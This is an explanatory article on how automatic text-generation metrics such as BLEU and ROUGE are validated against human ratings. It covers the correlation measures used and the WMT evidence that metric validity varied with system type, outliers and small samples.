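# How automatic text metrics lost validity as generation systems improved

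## How a text metric is checked against human judgment

Automatic text metrics are formulas or programs that score the quality of machine-written text, such as a translation or summary. The best known are BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced for machine translation in 2002, and ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced for summarisation in 2004. Both compare the machine's output with a reference, which is a human translation or summary of the same source, and measure how many words the two texts share. Researchers adopted these metrics because their scores correlated with human judgments. As generation systems improved, that correlation weakened in some settings and reversed in others, and in some cases it turned out to be an artefact of how researchers had measured it.

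Developers use automatic metrics because human rating is slow and expensive. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a competition between translation systems. In 2019 its organisers typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system where they could find enough annotators, according to *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020). Ratings also vary between raters, and Way (2018, *Quality expectations of machine translation*) calls human evaluation "slow, expensive and inconsistent". A developer who wants to try ten versions of a system in a week cannot commission thousands of ratings for each, but can compute BLEU for all ten in minutes.

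A metric's score is a stand-in for human ratings, so researchers check the metric by comparing its scores with ratings of the same texts. This is called metric validation, or meta-evaluation in much of the literature, and WMT has done it since 2007.

### What BLEU and ROUGE compute

BLEU works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. It also clips the matches: an n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. An output that consists of the word "budget" five times, set against a reference with one "budget", therefore has a p₁ of 1/5. The final score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP:

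BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the output has at least as many words as the reference. When the output is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference. Without the penalty, a system could reach a high precision by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Friday evening" and a system writes "the committee approved the budget on Friday". All seven of the system's words occur in the reference, along with five of its six two-word sequences, three of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The product 7/7 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4 is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.595. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/7), or 0.751, so the BLEU score is 0.45. Researchers usually multiply this by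 100 and report it as 45 BLEU points.

Another system writes "on Friday night the panel passed the new spending plan". Most readers would accept this as the same news, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so p₃ and p₄ are zero, which makes the BLEU score zero. A third system writes "the committee rejected the new budget on Friday evening", which reverses the meaning but gets a BLEU score of 0.66.

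ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. This suits summaries, which ought to cover the points in the reference. ROUGE-L takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. Many implementations then combine this recall with the corresponding precision. For the shortened translation, ROUGE-1 is 7/9 and ROUGE-2 is 5/8. All seven of its words appear in the reference in the same order, so ROUGE-L is also 7/9.

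| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened, meaning mostly kept | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| One word changed, meaning reversed | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Single sentences are a harsh test of BLEU because its designers meant it for whole documents, where it pools the n-gram counts before computing any precision. Way lists its use on individual sentences among the common misuses. The designers also intended it to be used with several references per source, although Mathur and colleagues note that recent practice has been to supply one. Unlucky wordings tend to even out over thousands of sentences, but they even out between two systems only if both depart from the reference's wording about equally often, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

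BLEU is still used despite its age and these weaknesses. The task description for WMT's automated evaluation track (WMT, 2026) lists it as a planned baseline, along with chrF, which matches runs of characters instead of words. The other baselines include COMET, a learned metric (a neural network trained on human ratings), and several general-purpose language models that serve as judges. All of them undergo the same comparison with human raters.

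### What the human raters do

The simplest way to collect human judgments is pairwise preference, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same source and picks the better one. WMT's data from 2008 to 2015 are relative rankings, in which raters put competing outputs in order of quality.

From 2016, WMT's metric evaluations used direct assessment. The annotator sees one translation at a time and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well it conveys the meaning of the source or the reference. Some annotators are stricter than others, so the organisers standardise each annotator's scores before averaging them. They also include control items among the translations to filter out careless ratings.

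Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires more work and training. The annotator marks every error in the translation with its category and severity, and a formula computes the overall score. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, each minor error generally subtracted one point and each major error five, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). A translation with two minor errors and one major error would score −7. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise in which annotators mark the faulty spans and their severity but not their categories, then set the overall score themselves on a slider, with guidance that 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025 and MQM for the other two.

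The newest variant shows the annotator several translations of the same document together. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this on English-to-Japanese translations by 12 models and found that it reduced annotation time and noise compared with rating each output alone. WMT adopted the protocol for 2026, with three outputs on screen at once.

Noise matters here because a metric cannot agree closely with raters who do not agree with each other. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer, is too generous, since some of those matches would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

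κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two raters choosing the better of two translations would agree half the time if they guessed. If they agree in 80% of cases, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The same 80% can give a much lower kappa when one answer is rare. If each rater flags one text in ten as unacceptable, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Raters who agree on 80% of these texts never flag the same one, and their kappa is −0.11.

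Lavie and colleagues had two independent ESA ratings for each translation, so researchers can also treat one human's ratings as a metric's scores and measure how well they match the other human's. This gives a realistic idea of how much agreement to expect from a metric.

### Measuring the agreement

A system-level comparison takes each translation system's mean human rating and mean metric score over the whole test set and checks whether the two sets of averages correlate. A segment-level comparison uses individual outputs, usually a sentence or a paragraph each. The table gives invented system-level averages for five systems.

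| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 34 |
| B | 82 | 36 |
| C | 80 | 35 |
| D | 78 | 33 |
| E | 56 | 22 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Its numerator multiplies each system's distance from the human mean (here 76) by its distance from the metric mean (32) and adds up the products. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. For these systems, r is 254 / √(520 × 130), or 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. System E contributes 200 of the 254 in the numerator.

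Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. The raters' order is A, B, C, D, E, and the metric's is B, C, A, D, E. Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's formula applied to the ranks, is 0.70.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs in which the metric and the raters favour the same system. Five systems make ten pairs. The metric puts B and C above A, though the raters put A above both, and it agrees with them on the other eight pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.8. Kendall's tau, an older rank correlation, gives the same information on a different scale. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) shows that tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, which is 0.6 here.

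Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues proposed, also takes into account how certain each verdict is. For a pair of systems i and j, one shuffles many times which system produced which translation, and records how often chance alone gives i a lead at least as large as the real one. That share is a p-value. A p-value near 0 means that i is clearly better, near 1 that j is, and 0.5 that the data cannot separate them. With pʰ for the p-value from human ratings and pᵐ for the one from metric scores,

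SPA = the average over all pairs of 1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|

Suppose that the difference between any two systems in the table has a standard error of 4 points in the human ratings and 2 points in the metric scores, and that the errors are normally distributed. The p-values for A against B are then about 0.31 for the human ratings and 0.84 for the metric. The metric has the order wrong, but neither the ratings nor the metric scores clearly separate the two systems, so the pair contributes 0.47 to SPA, compared with 0 under pairwise accuracy. The metric has the order right for C against D, but that pair contributes 0.85 rather than 1 because the metric separates the two systems more sharply than the raters do. SPA over all ten pairs is 0.85.

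All four measures fall if E leaves the competition, although no score in the table changes:

| Measure | All five systems | Without E |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| SPA | 0.85 | 0.74 |

WMT has used each of these measures in turn. It started with Spearman's coefficient, which penalises a metric as heavily for swapping two nearly equal systems as for swapping a good one and a bad one. In 2014 it moved to Pearson's, which a single very bad system can dominate. In 2021 it switched to pairwise accuracy, which, like Spearman's, ignores the size of the differences between systems. Pairwise accuracy is also coarse. On WMT's English–German data for 2022, Thompson and colleagues found that it gave 21 metrics only 11 distinct scores, while SPA, which WMT adopted in 2024, gave each metric a different score.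 A reader comparing published figures from different years therefore has to check first that they use the same measure.

A segment-level comparison can either pool all the outputs or group them by source text. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) group them, correlating metric and human scores for the different summaries of each document and then averaging over documents. Grouping avoids comparing outputs from easy sources with outputs from hard ones. Ties are also a problem, because two translations of a short sentence are often equally good. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) showed that researchers could in some situations game the usual versions of Kendall's tau by exploiting how those versions handle ties. Their alternative gives a metric credit for predicting a tie correctly. Averages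 over many translations are rarely exactly equal, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out, so the problem is minor at the system level.

Good agreement with human judgment on whole systems does not guarantee good agreement on single segments, or the reverse. In the 2025 results of Lavie and colleagues, the language model GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, reached a soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) of 0.849 on whole systems, against 0.789 for chrF. On single segments, chrF was more accurate, at 0.554 against 0.489.

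### Validity, and what a correlation belongs to

Metric validity is the degree to which differences in a metric's score reflect real differences in the quality its designers meant it to measure. A high correlation with human ratings is evidence of validity, but it is measured with a particular set of systems, texts, references and raters, and can change if any of them changes.

The choice of systems has a large effect on a metric's measured correlation with human judgment, and researchers easily overlook it. Deutsch, Dror and Roth split their summarisation data in half, computed 95% confidence intervals for a metric's system-level correlation on one half, and checked whether the intervals contained the correlation on the other half, which had different systems and documents. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty about the documents but treated the systems as fixed contained it in only 58%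 to 70% of trials across three datasets. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty about both contained it in 82% to 98%, but they were wide, leaving much doubt about how closely a metric would follow human raters on new systems.

Which kinds of quality the systems differ in matters too. An MQM score adds up errors of adequacy (wrong meaning) and of fluency (ungrammatical or unnatural wording). Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure the balance between the two as

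β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

with both variances taken across the competing systems. If β is close to 1, the systems differ mostly in adequacy, the human ranking is in effect an adequacy ranking, and metrics sensitive to adequacy come out on top. With a different group of entrants, fluency could decide the ranking and another metric could win. They found that the balance differed substantially between WMT datasets. Their remedy is to give the systems unequal weights until β reaches a value that the researcher has chosen on purpose, while keeping the weights as even as possible.

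References also differ from year to year. Professional translators wrote WMT's 2025 references from scratch. For 2026, WMT announced that any references would be machine translations, either corrected by people or selected by people or programs. An overlap metric could then favour a system whose wording resembles the machine translation behind the reference.

When a metric that once agreed with human raters stops doing so, there are five possible causes, and more than one can be at work:

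- The systems under comparison may lie closer together in quality than before, which lowers the correlation even if the metric's errors are no larger (range restriction).
- The metric may score one type of system too high or too low at equal quality, for instance because that type paraphrases more (system-dependent bias).
- The references may contain mistakes, or record only one of many good wordings, so that a better output can match them less well.
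- The human ratings may be too careless or too noisy to put good systems in the right order, in which case the metric may be right where it disagrees with them.
- Developers may train a system, or select among its outputs, so as to raise the metric's score, which can then rise without a matching gain in quality (tuning to the metric).

WMT's organisers have had to allow for systems tuned to automatic metrics in their own translation competition. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives an early ranking based on automatic scores and warns that it may favour systems that generate several candidate translations and use automatic scoring to choose among them. Human raters produced the official ranking. In its plan for the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) said that people would evaluate every system entered except obviously bad outliers, and that automatic scores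 would no longer decide which systems to drop.

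## BLEU from 2002 to 2018: a metric validated on one kind of system and used on others

In 2002 Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five English translations of about 500 sentences of Chinese news. Three came from commercial translation programs and two from people, one a native speaker of English and the other a native speaker of neither language. Two groups of ten raters scored 50 of the sentences in all five versions, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One group knew only English and judged readability and fluency. The other group consisted of Chinese speakers living in the United States, who could compare each translation with its source. BLEU's correlation with the mean ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the bilingual group. Reiter (2018) reports in *BLEU-Human Correlation is Increasing* that the median correlation was lower in every later year's studies.

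With only five systems, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to just under 1 around a correlation of 0.96. The three programs scored 5.3, 8.3 and 9.3 BLEU points and the two people scored 19.3 and 25.7, so about 90% of the variance in BLEU was between people and machines. A metric that gave every human translation a 1 and every machine translation a 0 would have correlated with BLEU at 0.95. Developers wanted to use BLEU to compare programs with each other, but the study had only three data points for that comparison, two of them one BLEU point apart.

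*Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (Coughlin, 2003) reported a later, larger test at Microsoft. It compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations covering seven language pairs and six translation systems, and found a correlation of 0.81. BLEU did better when two systems had translated the same sentences. In 59 of 62 such comparisons, it gave the higher score to the system the raters preferred. Coughlin concluded that automatic metrics could replace human raters for many purposes.

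However, her raters saw a reference translation but not the source, and most of the texts were computer manuals and support documents in a field they did not know. They rarely gave the top mark to a translation that differed from the reference. Among English–Spanish translations with a perfect average rating, 69% matched the reference word for word. Coughlin suspected that the raters were matching strings, like "expensive, slow versions of BLEU". If so, their agreement with BLEU is weak evidence that either was measuring quality. The systems she tested were also broadly similar. Microsoft's program did not rely on n-gram statistics to produce translations, and she presumed that its commercial rivals didn't either. She mentioned "very preliminary evidence" that programs that did rely on them received higher BLEU scores than other programs with similar human ratings.

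### Different word orders, same score

BLEU checks word order only within the short sequences it matches. The shortened translation in the previous section, "the committee approved the budget on Friday", consists of two runs of words that also appear in the reference, "the committee approved the" and "budget on Friday". Swapping them gives "budget on Friday the committee approved the", which has the same matches and the same BLEU score of 0.45.

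In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how many such rearrangements exist. If an output has k words and b of its adjacent word pairs occur in a reference, it splits into k − b runs. One can put these runs in any order without losing a match, which allows at least

(k − b)!

versions with a score at least as high. Their example, a machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami, has 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs. That leaves 8 runs and 8! = 40,320 possible orders. For some sentences from a leading system in a 2005 competition, the number exceeded 10⁷³. Words that match nothing can change freely too. In the Miami sentence, "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters" at no cost to the score.

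The count shows that a higher BLEU score doesn't guarantee a better translation. It doesn't measure how often BLEU misjudges actual translations, because no real system shuffles its phrases at random. The number of possible orders also shrinks as the output gets closer to the reference. With 15 matching pairs instead of 10, the Miami sentence would have 3! = 6 orders. The problem therefore eases as systems improve, unless they improve by writing good translations in words the reference doesn't use.

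### Systems that BLEU underrated

In the 2005 competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first of seven came sixth by BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues measured the agreement between BLEU and human ratings with R², the square of Pearson's correlation. For adequacy, R² was 0.14 with this entry and 0.87 without it. For fluency, it was 0.002 with the entry and 0.74 without it.

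In one sentence, the top-rated entry had "will not attend" for a reference's "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling". The judges gave it fours and fives out of five. Another system's output had about as many matching n-grams but left out the boycott, and the judges gave it twos and threes.

English speakers had helped produce the top-rated entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries, among which the correlation was high, came from similar systems. All six were phrase-based statistical systems, which learn from a large collection of human translations how phrases correspond and then string together likely ones. They had all learned from the same collection, and most of their developers had tuned them to BLEU.

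To test whether BLEU could also underrate a fully automatic system, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial rule-based program, with two statistical systems at translating European Parliament proceedings from French to English. They trained one statistical system on all the available text, 14 to 15 million words per language, and the other on one sixty-fourth of it, so that the weaker system's BLEU score would be only slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system. They rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied, whereas they would have rated it about the same as the weaker statistical system if BLEU had treated both types alike.

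This is system-dependent bias. One can write a system's score as

metric score = a + b × quality + d + error

where d is the same for all systems of one type but differs between types. Among systems of a single type, d shifts every score equally and leaves the correlation alone. Suppose that BLEU is exactly 0.4 times the human rating for statistical systems, and 8 points lower than that for rule-based ones. Three statistical systems with ratings of 60, 65 and 70 then score 24, 26 and 28. Three rule-based systems with ratings of 62, 67 and 72 score 16.8, 18.8 and 20.8. Within each type the correlation is 1, but across all six systems it is 0.18. If only the best rule-based system competes with the three statistical ones, it is −0.15. Testing on more sentences reduces the random error but not d.

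The size of the bias depended on the text. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reported on the 2006 edition of the workshop that became WMT. Most entrants had trained statistical systems on parliamentary proceedings, while Systran had not adapted its program to them. The organisers tested all systems on more proceedings and, as a surprise, on newspaper-style editorials.

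| Direction and test text | Systran's place by adequacy | Place by BLEU | BLEU points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| French–English, parliament | 9th of 10 | 10th | 9.4 |
| German–English, parliament | 9th of 10 | 10th | 11.4 |
| English–French, parliament | 4th of 7 | 7th | 6.9 |
| English–German, parliament | 6th of 7 | 7th | 8.3 |
| French–English, editorials | 3rd of 10 | 9th | 2.5 |
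| German–English, editorials | 1st of 10 | 8th | 3.3 |
| English–French, editorials | 1st of 7 | 1st | 0 |
| English–German, editorials | 1st of 7 | 2nd | 0.2 |

Neighbouring ranks are often within the margin of error, but some mismatches between BLEU and the raters are large. On parliamentary text translated from English to German, a statistical system from Valencia scored 13.4 BLEU to Systran's 9.8, although the raters judged its adequacy to be far lower than Systran's. Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU scores are higher for the exact jargon of a field, which statistical systems pick up from their training text, than for synonyms that a reader would accept. That fits Systran's much smaller BLEU deficits on editorials. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Systran still ranked near the bottom by BLEU on editorials translated into English, where the raters placed it at or near the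 top.

Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) found the same pattern a year later in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Systran took 32% of the first places in the human evaluation but 2% under automatic metrics. The University of Edinburgh's statistical system took 20% and 41% respectively, partly because it competed in every language pair. The automatic figures combine eleven metrics, so the problem was not limited to BLEU. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another, with a kappa of only 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. Random disagreement lowers correlations, but it would not by itself favour one company's translations.

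### Reiter's review of the evidence

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) systematically surveyed studies that compared BLEU with human evaluation. Reiter adapted his method from medicine, where researchers test whether a convenient measure such as viral load predicts how long and how well patients live. He searched the titles in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, and added every report on WMT's metric evaluations. He included studies that were in English, used a standard version of BLEU, reported a correlation with human evaluation, and covered at least five systems or five texts. This left 34 papers with 284 correlations.

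Reiter classed correlations of 0.85 and above as high, those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and the rest as low or negative, following thresholds used to judge substitute measures in medicine. Correlations were mostly medium or high only for machine translation at the system level. They were poor for individual translations. They were also poor for other natural language generation systems, whether the studies compared whole systems or single texts.

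In a 2018 review, Ehud Reiter concluded that BLEU was suitable for diagnostic work on translation systems, such as weeding out bad ideas during development. He found that the evidence did not support using it on other kinds of generated text or on individual outputs, and he argued that researchers should not rely on it as the main proof that a new method works.

The review could not settle the question of bias, because many papers did not report what kinds of system they had compared. The review required at least five systems, so it also excluded the Systran experiment, which had three. Only one reviewed paper compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all of its correlations were low or negative. No reviewed study measured the effect on real users.

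### The yearly record at WMT

Reiter also collected BLEU's correlations with human rankings of German–English and English–German news translation at WMT. The series starts in 2007 because Koehn and Monz gave no coefficient for 2006, when they thought the systems were too close together for strong conclusions about the correlation.

| Year | Coefficient | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
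| 2007 | Spearman | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | Spearman | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | Spearman | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | Spearman | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | Spearman | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | Spearman | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | Spearman | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | Pearson | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | Pearson | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | Pearson | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The average correlation for German–English rose from 0.43 in 2007–2012 to 0.87 in 2013–2016, and for English–German from 0.24 to 0.60. WMT's switch to Pearson's coefficient in 2014 does not explain the rise, because both correlations were already high in 2013. A single year's result is weak evidence, though, because with ten systems, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.89.

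Mathur and colleagues suggest that strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores, may have caused the low correlations in most years up to 2012. By 2016 few such systems remained in the competition, and human judges mostly placed them below the statistical ones. BLEU's correlation could rise without its bias shrinking, because a bias against rule-based systems still ranks them correctly when they are worse and has no effect when they are absent.

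The results for German fit this account. In *BLEU in Different Languages* (2018), Reiter gives a median correlation of 0.44 for translation into German, against 0.66 for Spanish, 0.76 for French, 0.79 for English and 0.85 for Czech. German's fairly free word order probably doesn't explain the low figure, since Czech word order is free too. Reiter points out that in 2015 the rule-based system ProMT competed in English–German but not in English–French or English–Czech, and that its BLEU score differed sharply from its human ratings. The German studies were also older than the Czech ones, with a median year of 2008 against 2013.

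Reiter called the rise "something of a mystery", and there are other possible reasons for it. Human evaluations may have become less noisy. BLEU may work best on output of middling quality, which systems had by then reached. Researchers may also have given up on approaches that BLEU scored badly, because they could not publish the work or get it funded, so fewer such systems entered the data. A reader of his post added that human translators increasingly worked from machine output, which would make the references more like machine output.

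Reiter found no similar rise in correlations for individual texts. Less noisy ratings should have raised those too, so this is some evidence against the first explanation and for a change in which systems took part. The explanations can't be tested properly because information on system types is missing.

In the decade up to 2016, machine translation improved, and so did BLEU's agreement with human raters. This contradicts the simple claim that better systems made BLEU less valid. Its clearest failures involved good systems of a type that it underrated. WMT's results in 2019 raised the separate question of whether BLEU could rank the best systems of a single type.

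Neural systems began to displace statistical ones around 2016, renewing the worry about bias. Way cites a comparison by Bentivogli and colleagues in which a neural system made about half as many word-order errors as its closest statistical rival, and its translations needed about a quarter fewer corrections. Neural translation typically gained around two BLEU points at the time, which Way thought far too small for such an improvement. But the neural system in that comparison led by more than five points, so BLEU did register a large gain where people had measured one. Mathur and colleagues report that most metrics correlated well with human judgment among neural systems.

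### Why researchers kept using BLEU

Criticism did little to reduce BLEU's popularity. The Kaitchup's *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* lists objections from 2006 onwards, including one from a 2015 paper by Tan and colleagues. Their system scored many BLEU points above a baseline, but human judges found its translations worse.

BLEU remained in use partly because of its low cost. It had also become part of how developers built statistical systems. Their standard tuning procedure, minimum error rate training, adjusts a system's settings to maximize an automatic score on sample sentences. Having human raters score each adjustment would be impractical.

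Researchers also kept using BLEU because results from a different metric could not be compared with years of published BLEU scores. There was no agreed successor either, although Slator, a language-industry news site, reported a survey that counted at least 108 new metrics between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 89% had never appeared in an ACL Anthology paper except those proposing them. The survey's researchers assumed that their colleagues ignored new metrics "for the sake of some comparability with previous work", and added that reviewers sometimes asked for BLEU or even wanted other metrics removed.

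BLEU's defenders also had a reasonable case. Even Callison-Burch and colleagues considered it appropriate for tracking broad, incremental changes to one system, for comparing systems built on similar principles, and for tuning until a better metric was available. Coughlin's 59 agreements in 62 comparisons support the first two uses, as does the R² of 0.87 among the six statistical systems at NIST.

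Researchers often use a metric to decide whether a new approach beats the established one. The new approach may well be a different type of system, in which case BLEU can hide a real improvement. Callison-Burch and colleagues named two lines of work that had failed to raise BLEU and perhaps deserved re-evaluation by human raters: choosing the right sense of ambiguous words, and adding grammatical structure to statistical translation.

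## The 2019 finding that metrics fail on the best translation systems

In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (2019), the organisers Ma, Wei and colleagues checked whether metrics also agreed with human raters among the best systems alone. They had direct assessment scores for 233 systems in 18 language pairs. For each language pair, they sorted the systems by human score and computed each metric's Pearson correlation with those scores over all the systems. They then repeatedly dropped the worst systems and recomputed the correlation until only the top four remained.

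English–German had 22 entrants, the most of any language pair. Over all 22, BLEU correlated with the human ratings at 0.97. Over the top ten the correlation was below 0.5, and over the top six and the top four it was negative, so higher BLEU scores tended to go with lower human ratings. Six other language pairs showed a similar decline towards zero or below: German–English, German–French, English–Kazakh, Lithuanian–English, Russian–English and Chinese–English. The decline affected most of the newer metrics as well as BLEU. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if their human assessments were sound, BLEU was "no longer a reliable metric for judging our best systems". Professional translators later re-rated WMT's 2020 translations, and their ratings gave reason to doubt that the 2019 human assessments were sound.

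The pattern had exceptions. English–Czech, English–Gujarati, English–Russian and Kazakh–English showed no strong decline, and for English–Chinese the correlations rose as weaker systems were removed. In some language pairs, a few reference-free metrics also agreed better with the raters on the top systems than on the full set.

Ma and colleagues also knew that their method had weaknesses. Correlations become noisier as the number of systems shrinks, and even people struggle to rank systems of nearly equal quality. In English–German, one very poor system accounted for much of the high correlation over the full set, while the correlation among most of the others was around 0.5. In their conference slides, they commented on a plot of these systems that "one outlier makes the task for metrics too easy".

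### Small groups of similar systems

Mathur and colleagues re-examined the same data in 2020. If metrics fail because systems have become too good, their correlation with human judgments should fall most where the best systems come closest to human translators. In 2019, the best systems came closest in four language pairs. Of these, the correlation fell for German–English and English–German, stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the top systems were far below human quality.

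They then replaced the shrinking group with a rolling window. They computed the correlation for the worst four systems, then recomputed it as they moved the window up one system at a time to the top four. They did the same with windows of eight. Every point on each curve uses the same number of systems, so a drop at the top can't come from a smaller sample.

The curves showed no consistent trend with quality, and those for groups of four systems were very unstable. In German–English, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 1 with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. These two groups share three systems, so replacing one system completely reversed the correlation. ESIM, a learned metric, showed the opposite pattern on the same systems.

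Such swings are normal in samples this small. If a metric's true correlation is 0.9, the usual approximation puts the correlation in 95% of samples between −0.45 and just under 1 for four systems, and between 0.53 and 0.98 for eight. A negative correlation among the top four systems is therefore weak evidence that the metric fails on them.

Researchers still publish correlations from even fewer systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares BLEU's ranking of three systems with the human ranking for each language. Spearman's coefficient is 1.0 for Fongbe, where the rankings match, and 0.5 for Hausa, where BLEU swaps second and third place. The study cautions that these values only describe agreement in rank, but marks the 1.0 as statistically significant. Three systems can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match the human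 one a sixth of the time.

Mathur and colleagues suggested that the low correlations reflect how close in quality the systems in a group are, whether the group is at the top of the ranking or further down. They did not show that metrics are reliable on strong systems. They thought that the 10 to 15 systems in a typical language pair provided too little data to tell whether reliability falls as quality rises.

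### Very bad systems and the outlier rule

Correlations from small samples are unstable, which casts doubt on the low ones, but the high ones over all systems were misleading too. Metrics usually give a very bad system a low score, and one such system can dominate Pearson's coefficient, as system E did in the first section. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 English–German systems at random, and every metric they examined correlated above 0.97 whenever the sample included the worst system.

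To decide which systems count as outliers, they used the human scores alone. A system on which the metric and the raters disagree wildly can also look like an outlier, but removing it would hide an error by the metric. Their rule has three steps:

1. Find the median human score, then the median distance of the systems from it. Multiply that distance by 1.483, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution. The result is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
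2. For each system, subtract the median from its score and divide by the MAD.
3. Discard the system if the result is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

The five invented systems there had human ratings of 84, 82, 80, 78 and 56. Their median is 80, and their distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 24. The median distance is 2, so the MAD is about 3. System E, rated 56, is 8.1 MADs below the median and is removed. The other four are all within 1.4 MADs of the median. A rule based on the mean and the ordinary standard deviation would have kept E, which is only 1.75 standard deviations below the mean because its low score pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation.

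Under the rule, 12 of the 18 language pairs had outlier systems. Removing them lowered BLEU's correlation in ten of the 12 pairs. It fell from 0.97 to 0.81 for English–German, with two systems removed, and from 0.85 to 0.58 for English–Kazakh, with two of eleven removed. Most of the other drops were smaller, and English–Kazakh was the only pair with a correlation below 0.7 afterward.

For English–German, removing the outliers also widened the gap between BLEU and ESIM. BLEU had seemed almost as good, at 0.97 against 0.99, but among the remaining 20 systems it was well behind, at 0.81 against 0.93.

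Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. Most metrics overrated one poor Gujarati–English system, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. The lower figure reflects a real scoring error, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. According to Shayegh and Kazemi, the demonstration by Mathur and colleagues led researchers to look for alternatives to Pearson's coefficient.

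### Choosing between two systems

Researchers mostly use metrics to compare two systems, not to rank 22, so Mathur and colleagues also examined all 1,362 pairs of systems that competed in the same language direction in 2019. They tested the difference between the systems in each pair for statistical significance, once in the human ratings and once in the metric's scores.

A metric can make two kinds of error in such a comparison. It can report an improvement where the raters see no clear difference, or miss a difference that is clear to them. (The paper's abstract and its analysis use the labels "type I" and "type II" for these errors in opposite senses.) BLEU often made both:

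| Difference in BLEU | Verdict of the human raters |
|---|---|
| Not statistically significant | One system clearly better in about half of the pairs |
| Significant, up to 3 points | No clear difference in more than half of the pairs |
| Significant, 3 to 5 points | No clear difference in about a quarter of the pairs |

Most published improvements at the time were between 1 and 2 BLEU points. For differences of that size, human raters judged the higher-scoring system to be better only about half the time. Requiring a larger gain would reduce false improvements but reject more good ideas, and Mathur and colleagues found no threshold that avoided both problems. Reiter (2020) noted in *Small differences in BLEU are meaningless* that prestigious conferences still readily accepted papers based on small gains in metric scores.

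The figures probably overstate how often BLEU shows an improvement that does not exist. A difference that is not significant in the human ratings may still be real, since a couple of thousand ratings per system are too few to detect every small gain. When BLEU misses an improvement that the raters clearly saw, the error is harder to attribute to a shortage of ratings.

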